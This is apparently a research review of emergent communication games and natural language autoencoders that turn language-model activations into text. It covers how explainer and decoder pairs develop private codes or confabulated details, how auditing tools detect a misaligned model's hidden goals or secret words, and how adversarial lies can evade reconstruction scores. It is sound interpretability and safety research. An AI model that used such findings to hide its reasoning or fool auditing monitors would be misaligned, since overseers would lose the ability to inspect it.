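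Rita and colleagues explain the effect of learning speed by considering two extremes. If the listener learns far faster than the speaker, it masters the speaker's current code before the speaker changes it. Any code with a different message for each object then gets the highest possible score, even a very disorderly one. If the listener learns far more slowly, the speaker faces a practically fixed listener and has to settle on the few messages this listener handles best. Two speakers with the same slow listener will tend to settle on the same messages.

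### Ambiguity and fit

A second paper from an overlapping team turned this argument into an equation. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) considered a speaker and listener that share the log loss described earlier, and showed that the loss always splits into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average of KL(best listener ‖ actual listener)

X is the object and M is the message. The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that remains for an ideal listener, one that knows exactly how the speaker uses each message. It is zero when every message picks out a single object. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal listener's beliefs about the object and the actual listener's.

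Suppose a message fits two equally likely objects. The ideal listener gives each a probability of one half, so the information loss is 1 bit. If the actual listener gives each only one quarter and spreads the rest over objects the speaker never describes this way, its total loss is 2 bits. The extra bit is the co-adaptation loss. The speaker could remove the information loss by making the message less ambiguous. The speaker could also remove the co-adaptation loss by choosing wording that the listener already understands, or the listener could remove it by learning.

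Only the second term gives the speaker an incentive to account for how its listener interprets messages. At the fast-listener extreme, the listener always adapts perfectly and keeps that term at zero, so the speaker only has to avoid ambiguity.

To see how this affects a code, the researchers trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects with six attributes of ten values each. The information loss soon fell to near zero, even for objects outside the training set. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker's messages were unambiguous, but the listener was memorising what they meant for the training objects.

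The researchers then changed how the listener learned. One listener trained continuously alongside the speaker, as is usual. Another restarted from random weights after every update to the speaker and trained for a set number of steps. A third also restarted each time, but trained only until its results on a separate set of objects stopped improving. To judge the finished codes, they trained a new listener on each speaker's messages and measured how much it could recover about unseen objects.

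| Listener during training | Attributes a new listener recovered | Compositionality, on a scale up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 58% | 0.22 |
| Trained continuously, with the best standard remedies for overfitting | 87% | 0.30 |
| Restarted, trained until it stopped improving | 95% | 0.39 |
| Restarted, trained for the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

The codes were best when the listener trained for 50 to 250 steps after each restart. With fewer than 50 steps, the listener learned too little for the game to succeed. Beyond 250, the codes got worse, eventually becoming about as bad as with the continuous listener. This is a reason for designers not to conclude from the speed results that a weaker listener is better. The listener has to learn enough to give the speaker useful feedback, but the codes get worse once it memorizes the speaker's quirks.

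Similar gains appeared with photographs when training data was scarce. With 1% of a set of celebrity faces, restarting the listener raised success on unseen images from 39% to 69%. With the full set, success rose only from 94% to 97%. The compositionality score didn't rise with success in these image games, so a code can become easier to use on new cases without scoring as more compositional.

### Restarting listeners and adding more of them

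Restarting the listener was already an established idea. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, showed that compositional codes are easier to teach. If new listeners keep arriving, a code they learn quickly earns more reward, because the speaker spends less time being misunderstood after each reset. Researchers call these resets iterated learning when they use them to imitate how a language passes from one generation to the next.

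Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, applied iterated learning to properties that a single picture can't show. Two speakers watched video of balls rolling down a ramp, and a listener had to say which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. The speakers trained with three listeners at once, and every 40 rounds all three listeners started again from random weights. Out of 80 runs, 54% produced compositional codes, compared with 20% of runs without iterated learning. Accuracy on unseen combinations of properties was about 77% either way, so the restarts changed the code's structure more than its usefulness to the listener.

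In the same study, no run of a LazImpa variant produced a compositional code. The variant penalized unpredictable messages instead of long ones, so it doesn't directly test the 2020 system. The result is still a reason to doubt that pressure for efficiency makes codes easier to interpret. The most effective change was to the speakers rather than the listeners. When Kaszyński divided each video among three or four speakers, every run produced a compositional code.

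Adding listeners without restarting them is a weaker remedy. Rita and colleagues found no benefit from raising the number of speakers and listeners to as many as 20 of each when all of them learned at the same speed. When learning speeds differed, larger groups did better, and compositionality rose by 22% on average from groups of 2 to groups of 20. The researchers suggest that the slowest listeners act as a bottleneck, because the speakers have to suit them too. Still, these groups didn't beat the best small group with a fast speaker and a slow listener. Having many listeners per speaker also helped, probably because each listener then gets fewer turns to learn and so learns more slowly.

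*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what goes wrong in a group. The researchers trained ten networks to pick out one celebrity face among ten using a single symbol. In one version, five networks always spoke and five always listened. In the other, all ten took both roles, and the listener also learned to imitate the speaker. The researchers trained both groups until they succeeded 95% of the time, then measured how often two speakers would use the same symbol for the same scene. Speakers agreed 74% of the time when every network took both roles and 16% of the time when the roles were fixed.

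With fixed roles, each speaker developed its own vocabulary and the listeners learned all of them. This took about 20 million interactions, compared with 500,000 for the other group, but the difference was not visible in the final success rate. Adding imitation to the fixed-role group had little effect. A shared code also helped newcomers. As the researchers raised the weight on imitation, the number of interactions a new listener needed to learn the group's code fell from about 10,000 to under 5,000.

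Most explaining models have fixed roles, meaning the speaker never has to understand anyone else's explanations. If a designer adds more co-trained listeners, they may therefore all learn the same odd wording. Listeners that restart, learn slowly or stay fixed put more pressure on the speaker.

### Freezing the listener

When the networks start with a human language, a speaker and listener trained together can develop a private code made of ordinary words. Researchers call this language drift, and Stöpler and colleagues froze their listener partly to limit it.

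Freezing the listener doesn't fully prevent meanings from drifting. Stöpler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, *Multi-agent Communication Meets Natural Language* (2020), in which meanings drifted even with a fixed listener because the speaker learned to exploit statistical oddities in the listener's responses. A fixed listener may react to some wording in ways that people wouldn't, and the speaker can find that wording by trial and error. Stöpler and colleagues trained for only 240 steps, which may be too few for the speaker to learn this.

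A frozen listener also can't help a speaker that has had very little training. When Stöpler and colleagues replaced the standard pretrained T5 speaker with one they had trained from scratch on 70 million tokens, the reward never rose and the speaker's output soon became nonsense. The pretrained T5 did better, but the game still didn't improve its grammar.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) describes the opposite problem, a listener that knows too little to give useful feedback. The researchers trained two simulated robot arms to move an object together when only one arm could see the target. The arms could exchange one of four symbols at each decision. They succeeded 94% of the time with a code the researchers wrote. When the arms had to invent their own code, they succeeded 56% of the time, not clearly better than the 49% they achieved without messages.

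The researchers then started the invented-code runs with the networks that had trained on the written code, so the listening arm could already act on useful messages. Success rose to 86%. The arms also inherited their movement skills and had twice as much training in total, so the listener's ability to use messages doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the invented code worked once the speaker could find it. A competent starting listener makes that search easier, whether or not its weights change afterwards.

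### Measuring how private a code is

Chauhan and Bera also measured how far a code depends on the pair that invented it. In this task, a drone can see which of four sectors contains the goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle that can't. They trained 25 pairs that differed only in their random starting points. The original pairs succeeded 98% of the time, but speakers matched with listeners from other pairs succeeded 14% of the time.

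They then fitted a decoder to predict the sector from one pair's symbols. Always guessing the most common sector, without using the symbols, would be right 44.5% of the time.

| What the decoder reads | Correct sector |
|---|---|
| Symbols from the pair it was fitted to | 53.5% |
| Symbols from other pairs | 27.1% |
| Symbols from other pairs, after the best relabelling | 41.6% |
| Nothing, always naming the most common sector | 44.5% |

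A decoder fitted to one pair confidently misreads other pairs' symbols and does worse than if it ignored them. The first figure is only 9 points above the baseline, perhaps because the drone has just four symbols, which must also convey which way the vehicle should steer.

The third row tests whether the pairs use the same code with different labels. Relabelling recovers over half of the decoder's loss, but the result is still below the baseline. When the researchers relabelled symbols between mismatched partners in the task itself, they recovered only 17% of the lost success. A shuffled relabelling, which ought to be useless, recovered 9%. With four symbols, only 24 relabellings are possible. The codes must also differ in how they divide up the situations, so replacing each symbol with another can't translate between them.

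This is a useful pattern for a privacy test. It compares three listeners: the speaker's own partner, strangers, and strangers who have had help translating. The baseline matters as much as any of them, because a constant guess does better than 41.6%, which would otherwise look respectable with four sectors to choose from.

### From small networks to language models

The two-part form of the loss follows from algebra, so it applies to large language models as well as small networks, provided the speaker and listener share this kind of reward. A large co-trained listener can bring the second term close to zero, and the speaker then has little reason to adapt its messages to any other reader. In the game with objects, larger listeners learned new codes faster. If the same holds for language models, a more capable listener is riskier to co-train, even if it would be a good choice with its weights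 frozen.

The results on message length are less likely to carry over. The repetitive 29-symbol messages came from randomly initialized networks with no prior training, whereas a pretrained speaker starts out writing English. The T5 summaries also grew when length wasn't penalized, but they did so because a longer summary contained more of the passage. The effect of penalizing length seems more robust, because it appeared both in the invented codes and in English.

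These experiments provide very little evidence about listeners that reason poorly. The objects were lists of attributes, and even the smallest listeners could master a trained speaker's code given enough time. The speaker never has to leave out a difficult step because its listener couldn't follow it, so the games can't show whether a weak listener forces the speaker to explain clearly or only makes its explanations worse. The games also contain no gaps in background knowledge, since neither side begins with any.

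Compositionality is also a poor substitute for legibility. A private code that swaps the words "Ohio" and "Texas" is as compositional as English, and a new listener would learn it just as fast from the speaker's messages. A person would misread it, because people read with meanings they already know, while the new listeners in these experiments learned meanings from the speaker.

That difference could make restarts more useful with language models than they were in the games. A restarted network in a Lewis game has no prior language, so restarts favour any code that is quick to learn. A language model returned to its original weights can already read English, and it would misread "Ohio" until it was trained on the new meaning. After each restart, the speaker would therefore lose some reward for every word whose meaning had shifted, unless the listener had time to learn the new meanings before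 the speaker's next updates.

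## Training an explainer with a language model as its decoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains a speaker together with a decoder, a large language model that acts as the listener. The decoder never restarts during training, so it can learn whatever the speaker's words come to mean. This kind of listener looked riskiest in the signalling games, but unlike the small networks in those games, the speaker and decoder can already use English when training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 and trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models.

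### The two halves and their score

The researchers leave the model under study, the target, unchanged. It reads a passage, and they record its activation at the last token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale every activation to the same length, so the explainer and decoder only have to get its direction right.

The speaker, or verbalizer, is a complete copy of the target. The researchers give it a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and they insert the activation where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short paragraphs.

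The decoder, or reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text inside its own prompt, and a learned adjustment converts the decoder's internal state at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

Both halves train to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

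FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the pair ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the pair reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A pair that does no better than the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares vectors, not claims, so a high score doesn't establish that any sentence in the text is true.

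### The warm start and the reinforcement learning

A pair of plain copies of the target is a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training on example texts.

Claude Opus 4.5 writes the examples. It reads each passage up to the token that the activation came from and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude never sees the activation, so its lists are educated guesses about what the activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce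 unknown biases. After this warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. At each step, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for every activation in a batch. The reconstructor takes one supervised learning step towards rebuilding the activations from those descriptions, and the verbalizer takes one step towards the descriptions that gave the smallest reconstruction errors. The reconstructor serves as a fixed scorer for the verbalizer within each step, but the two adapt to each other over the whole run.

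The usual drift penalty, measured from the end of the warm start, helps keep the verbalizer's text fluent. Its text is also capped at just under 500 tokens, which is shorter than the passages, so it can't copy out a whole passage for the reconstructor to read. There is no penalty for length below the cap, but a verbalizer that reaches the cap has to drop one thing to add another.

FVE then climbs to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

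The researchers reward the verbalizer with the negative logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was substantially better written at the same FVE. The listener was the same kind of model in both cases, so the listener isn't necessarily the cause of poor prose.

### Readable text with false details

Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. This is possible under the relabelling argument, and these runs show that it can happen with large language models.

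With the warm start, the text stayed readable and became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Writing quality meanwhile declined steadily, which is unsurprising because nothing in the reward encouraged good writing.

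Many of the specific claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. A model checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the passage and found support for 64% of those about themes, 28% of those that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of those about finer details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens.

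Nothing in the objective requires the text to mean anything to a person, and the explainer and decoder are both powerful enough to develop a code that nobody else could read. The researchers think enough optimization would probably produce such a code eventually. They haven't seen one in their own warm-started runs, where paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little. However, Dingeto (2026) found private codes in all five standard runs of a small synthetic version in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where the true content of every activation was known.

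The other failure the researchers anticipated was copying, and the explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the passage. These quotations help the reconstructor a great deal but give an auditor no new information, since the auditor already has the passage.

### Starting from false statements

If several kinds of text earn about the same reward, the warm start should determine which kind the verbalizer writes. Later researchers tested this using the released code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the 0.752 listed on Hugging Face for the original release, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The difference is probably because they used a fifth as many documents.

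They first ended each of Claude's texts with a harmless sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and after the warm start the verbalizer repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Next they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, which should be harder to separate out. After 100 steps 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. These explanations were capped at 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

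The researchers also tried a warm start on false statements. They asked Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write related statements that were entirely untrue. For a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the reconstructor reading these statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that had learned from Claude's honest guesses. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap, and the pair that started from false statements finished at 0.68.

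The researchers tested whether the text had become more truthful by having Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and score each one against the passage. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, since nobody knows for certain what is true of the activation. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7% for the pair with the false start and fell from 21% to 7.6% for the ordinary pair.

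Two further runs suggest that other kinds of text also work. In one, the warm start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which covers the end of the passage. In the other, the verbalizer was trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage, but it quoted poorly and wrote loose imitations of the passage instead.

| What the verbalizer learned to write in the warm start | Final FVE |
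|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 |
| Claude's false statements | 0.68 |
| The last paragraph of Claude's guesses | 0.67 |
| The last 64 tokens of the passage | 0.67 |

The quoting run was a quick experiment in which its author had limited confidence, and all four runs used the same small model. Even so, such similar scores for such different texts suggest that good reconstruction does not require a good description.

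They do fit the formula for training with a drift penalty. If true and false descriptions earn nearly the same reward, the odds between them stay close to where the warm start put them. The penalty that keeps an ordinary NLA writing fluent English would then also help keep an NLA with a bad warm start writing false descriptions. A designer should therefore check the warm-start texts for accuracy as carefully as the reward.

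The formula doesn't explain why the ordinary pair became less truthful. The verbalizer may learn to guess because a specific wrong guess helps the reconstructor more than a vague true statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline in their Claude models. The Opus 4.6 NLA was also far more accurate than the Qwen one, despite a lower FVE (0.61 against 0.70). A more capable target may produce a better-informed verbalizer, but the two studies also differ in their data, judges and explanation length.

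### Are these messages cues?

The success of the last paragraph suggests that the reconstructor may need little more than a cue. Even Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the final word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor is a copy of the network that produced the activation. If it reads text about exercise that ends with the fragment "exer", its layers will produce much the same activation as the target's did at "exer" in the original passage.

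Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, explains in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that the reward favours text that puts the listener into a similar state, whether or not the text says what that state means. He thinks this pressure is especially strong when the listener is a fine-tuned copy of the target. In one of his examples, a passage about Alice giving apples to Bob produces a description about Sarah giving away marbles. When his decoder read descriptions like this, the correct activation could still be identified among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

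Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well a listener can reconstruct activations from nearby words alone. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of each passage instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at all 12 of those positions reached about 0.8. This verbalizer also copied more of the passage, and its explanations contained a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens from it on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

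So the messages work like cues, with the listener supplying most of the content, but they aren't short. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for another small model, Qwen3-8B, that were penalized 0.002 per token. Their explanations were about 40% shorter, with a fairly small loss. The standard explanations must therefore contain a good deal of unnecessary text, as one would expect when length isn't penalized. With a larger penalty, it would be worth checking what disappears first. The quoted final word is short and very useful to the reconstructor, so it would probably outlast the themes that auditors read the explanations for.

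Unlike "Lone Star", an NLA explanation is easy for a person to follow. But the reconstructor depends most on what the explanation says about the end of the passage, which the person could have read in the passage itself. The explanation also surrounds this information with confident guesses.

There is some evidence that the words keep their ordinary meanings for the reconstructor. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA explanation indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that the rabbit became a mouse and the carrots became cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted a mouse. Šekrst and Geld argue that a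 similar edit, to an explanation about rewards, doesn't prove that the explanation had described a belief, because the model may just be responding to the content of the edit. That is a fair objection to treating the text as a report of the model's thoughts, but the edit could have a predictable effect only if the reconstructor gave the new words roughly their ordinary meanings.

### When reconstruction improves and auditing doesn't

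Text with many false details can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without any access to the model's training data. A designer still needs to know whether more training against the reconstructor makes the text better for this kind of work.

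Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B across four versions of the recipe and tested the explanations at intervals over 500 steps. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but after that the scores moved in different directions.

| What the explanation had to reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model had learned to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
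| A concept that the researchers had added to the model's activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer | No further improvement |
| The age group of a blog's author | No further improvement |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| A method that the model could have used to solve a maths problem in its head | Declined |

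Reconstruction improved throughout, even while the last two scores were falling. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations contain the information about maths methods and historical periods, but that it helps little in rebuilding them, so the verbalizer, limited to 150 tokens, gradually replaces it with material that helps the reconstructor more. For the hints and the bloggers' ages, they think the activations may contain little more to report.

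Chalnev found that the descriptions often left out information that was present in the activation. He gave his model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a simple statistical classifier could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time. The descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time, and mostly included numbers like 5, 10 or 12 regardless of the problem.

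The reconstructor could probably learn to use a sentence about historical periods, but such a sentence would help little with its task. These omissions therefore differ from the ones people usually worry about with weak listeners, where a speaker leaves out what the listener can't follow. Even a capable listener can make a message worse for the reader if its task differs from the reader's. The practical response is to save copies of the verbalizer throughout training and choose between them using tests that resemble its intended use. In these runs, someone who cared about maths reasoning would have picked a much earlier copy than the one with the highest FVE.

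### Rewarding true claims

An obvious remedy for the reconstructor's tolerance of false claims is to add a second listener that penalizes them. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9, given the passage and several possible continuations, and added that score to the reconstruction reward. They instructed the judge to give the most credit to specific, correct claims and almost none to claims that were true but vague.

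Applying this reward throughout training made false claims less common, but it also made the text vague. One passage was about a university event for students of Korean. The standard NLA called it a presentation by a student organization at Berkeley promoting a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago, which is specific but invented. The NLA with the accuracy reward described an academic event or announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". That is true, but an auditor would learn very little from it. The message was degraded even though the judge was a strong model with explicit instructions against vagueness. A verbalizer that can't tell from an activation which university the passage mentions may score better by naming none than by risking a penalty.

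Using the accuracy reward only briefly worked better. The researchers trained for 500 steps on reconstruction and then added the accuracy reward for 50 more. Claims became substantially more accurate, while the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that the explanations became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Perhaps the verbalizer had learned to leave out anything that didn't fit the passage. If so, that is worrying, because auditors often look for thoughts that the passage wouldn't lead anyone to expect.

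The blog post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* presents a version of the remedy that takes fewer resources. It reports that when an NLA was trained on the larger Qwen 3.6-27B, the passage didn't support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations. The reconstructor still depended on these specifics. Swapping them for others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072.

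The post concludes that false names carry most of the information. If the verbalizer writes "James" where the passage has "Mike", the reconstructor can still use the fact that a man's name appears there. This comes close to a private code because it misleads a reader who takes "James" literally, although a reader who knew to treat every name as a rough indication of its type would lose little. However, the swap also replaced quotations, which may have included the final words of the passage. NLAs often get those words right, so some of the drop in FVE could come from losing true details.

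The explainer then trained for 800 more steps with an added reward for the share of names and numbers in its explanation that appear word for word in the passage. That share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, and the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Accuracy improved without making reconstruction worse, which supports the view that the original reward barely distinguished true names from false ones. A panel of ten language models preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. When the panel compared explanations from before and after the original training, it preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time, close to chance.

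An explainer can easily satisfy a word-for-word check in unhelpful ways, for instance by leaving out any uncertain name. The check also gives no credit for a correct paraphrase. Both accuracy rewards have a more basic limit, which is that they only check claims about the passage. They can't check a statement such as "the model suspects that this is a test" because nothing in the passage corresponds to it, and the judge in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment neither rewarded nor penalized claims it couldn't check. Better accuracy about the passage may make such statements more trustworthy, but neither experiment tested that.

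### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varies only the reconstructor's size or freezes the reconstructor while the verbalizer trains, and no other published NLA run appears to do either. The results therefore describe one kind of listener, a strong decoder that adapts to its speaker, and don't show how much of the outcome is due to its strength and how much to its adapting.

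None of the following work isolates the effect of the reconstructor's capability. The three Claude models differ in capability, and so do their reconstructors, but their verbalizers, amount of training and activations differ too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison of scale. The blog post on Qwen 3.6-27B used a frozen reconstructor only to score edited explanations after training. Bazzani and Mossing changed the information available to the verbalizer. They also had the reconstructor rebuild activations from five layers instead of one, which brought no clear benefit. Chalnev proposed replacing his decoder with a different kind of model to reduce the reward for guessing at the passage, but he hadn't yet tried it.

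The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with the released code. Researchers could train one verbalizer with the usual reconstructor, a second with a reconstructor frozen after the warm start, and a third with a smaller reconstructor that keeps learning. All three would need the same warm-start texts, drift penalty and token cap. People would then read the explanations and try to spot planted errors, since FVE alone isn't enough to tell a good description from a false one.

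Freezing the reconstructor would stop the pair from developing new meanings, but it would probably lower FVE and wouldn't make the text true. In the false-start experiment, the reconstructor had already learned to read false statements before reinforcement learning began, so freezing it then would have preserved that false convention. A frozen reconstructor might also have quirks that the verbalizer could learn to exploit, as speakers have done with other frozen listeners. Freezing therefore makes most sense when people have already checked that the warm-start texts are accurate and that the reconstructor responds to their meaning.

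## Checking whether anyone but the trained decoder can read the message

A message that works for its trained decoder can still fail other readers, either because it uses a private code or because it is in ordinary English but leaves out information they need. Several tests can reveal these problems. Most don't change the speaker, so a designer can run them on a finished autoencoder.

### Flip one claim at a time

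The tester replaces one claim in the message with a false alternative of the same kind and runs the decoder again. If the rebuilt activation is noticeably worse, the reconstruction depended on that claim. Dingeto measured the change on a scale where 0 is the average score against unrelated activations and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

On this scale, the explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims in them, one at a time, and only 2.1% of the flips lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. So a message can produce a good reconstruction even though hardly any of its details matter individually.

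The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction isn't sensitive enough to catch everything. In one control, it picked out a topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation definitely contained that topic. Flipping a claim may also have little effect on reconstruction when the rest of the message implies the original claim. That may be why the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, which swapped all the names, numbers and quotations at once, found a much larger effect.

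Many of the details in the verbalizer's explanations probably weren't in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the activations directly. After a correction for chance, these probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%. The verbalizer seems to get the rough subject of the passage from the activation and fill in the rest.

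The edits need checking too. When a closed commercial model wrote the flips, nearly a third were invalid, mostly because they changed more than the intended claim. The unintended changes made the decoder look about seven times as dependent on details as it really was.

What the flip test can't show is whether a claim is true. A decoder might depend heavily on a false one.

### Replace the trained decoder

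Dingeto built two artificial worlds from templates, one of short stories and one of marketplace transactions, to know exactly which claims were true. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the two groups, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. A small NLA, trained by the standard recipe, then describes the activation.

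In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, and still scored 0.94:

| Claim in the explanation | Truth | Drop in score after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| At the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Carrying a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Goes on to paint | Juggles | 0.14 |
| Finds a shell | Finds a bead | 0.00 |

The decoder depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The word "paint" can't describe anything in the activation, because the activity hadn't appeared yet, so the verbalizer must have been using it to pass on something else. Where such codes developed, as they did in all five standard runs, the share of claims that the decoder depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

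The next step is to give the same messages to an independent decoder that has never seen the pair's output. When Dingeto did this, dependence on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, on a scale where 1 means every flip mattered, but dependence on the true claims remained.

The independent decoder reads the true claims as well as the trained decoder does but gets almost nothing from the false ones, so it must lack the pair's convention for the false claims. A decoder that was merely weaker would respond less to the true claims too. Unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain the result either. Dingeto trained another independent decoder on differently worded sentences with the facts in a different order, and the figures changed by at most about 0.05.

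A fall in the overall score is much weaker evidence of a private code. Denamganaï cites a test by Audrey Anurin in which one model's decoder read explanations written for another's. The resulting loss was equivalent to undoing 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. It could come from a private code or from harmless habits of style that the original decoder had learned to expect. Only a comparison of true and false claims can tell these causes apart.

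The test also misses any convention that both decoders share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that the style of Claude's warm-start texts persisted through training. If two autoencoders start from similar texts, their decoders may interpret messages in the same odd ways, and swapping the decoders would not reveal this.

### Changing the model under study

The obvious fixes for the problems Dingeto found did not work. When the verbalizer was rewarded for claims that the decoder depended on, it raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences, and the independent audit showed no improvement. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased content that probes could previously read.

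The remedy that worked, called RECAP, also trains the target model, but towards facts from outside the autoencoder. A designer chooses some content in advance and attaches small linear classifiers to the model's activations. The model then trains to reduce

language-modelling loss + w × the classifiers' error

where w sets how much the chosen content matters. The second term gives the model a reason to keep that content in a form that a simple probe can read.

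In the artificial worlds, independent probes could then read the chosen content every time, and new autoencoders described it correctly nearly every time. No codes appeared in any of the five runs, but the language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

RECAP worked only partly on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to track which had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. False words that the decoder depended on became less of a problem but didn't disappear. A probe was much more reliable than the text. At the same coverage, about 80% of the words it identified were correct.

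Enlarging the decoder from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters didn't make the text any more accurate. This is the closest thing to a test of decoder size in an NLA, though even the smaller decoder was about three times the size of the target model. The result suggests that the main difficulty in this case was putting the content into words.

The probe can therefore check the text. Dingeto tested this with an adversary that replaced true words with false ones, choosing the lies that hurt the reconstruction score least. The best lies avoided 87% of the usual penalty, so the reconstruction score is unreliable for detecting lies, even when it works well for ordinary mistakes. The probe still scored a true word higher than a false one 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it.

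RECAP has serious limits for auditors. It has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't help with a model that nobody is allowed to change. It protects only the chosen content, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. It also doesn't show that the model uses the content. Altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, which supports Šekrst and Geld's objection that text can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does.

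### Paraphrase the message

A cheaper test is to have an unrelated model reword the message and see whether the original decoder can still use it. Dingeto did this for the released Qwen autoencoder, along with several harsher edits:

| Edit to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 85% |
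| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The decoder evidently responded to the words' meaning, since a code based on exact wording would not have survived a paraphrase. Denamganaï got a similar result by measuring the angle by which an edit moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the angle to another conversation's explanation. The median paraphrase moved it by 0.021, and shuffling the words moved it by 0.152.

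Denamganaï concludes that any private convention lies mostly in word order. That is possible, but ordinary English also depends on word order, and shuffling moves the quoted final word away from the end of the message, when the decoder may rely on its position. A stronger sign of a convention is that, with equal amounts of rewording, the outside model's paraphrases did slightly more damage than word substitutions to which the verbalizer assigned high probability.

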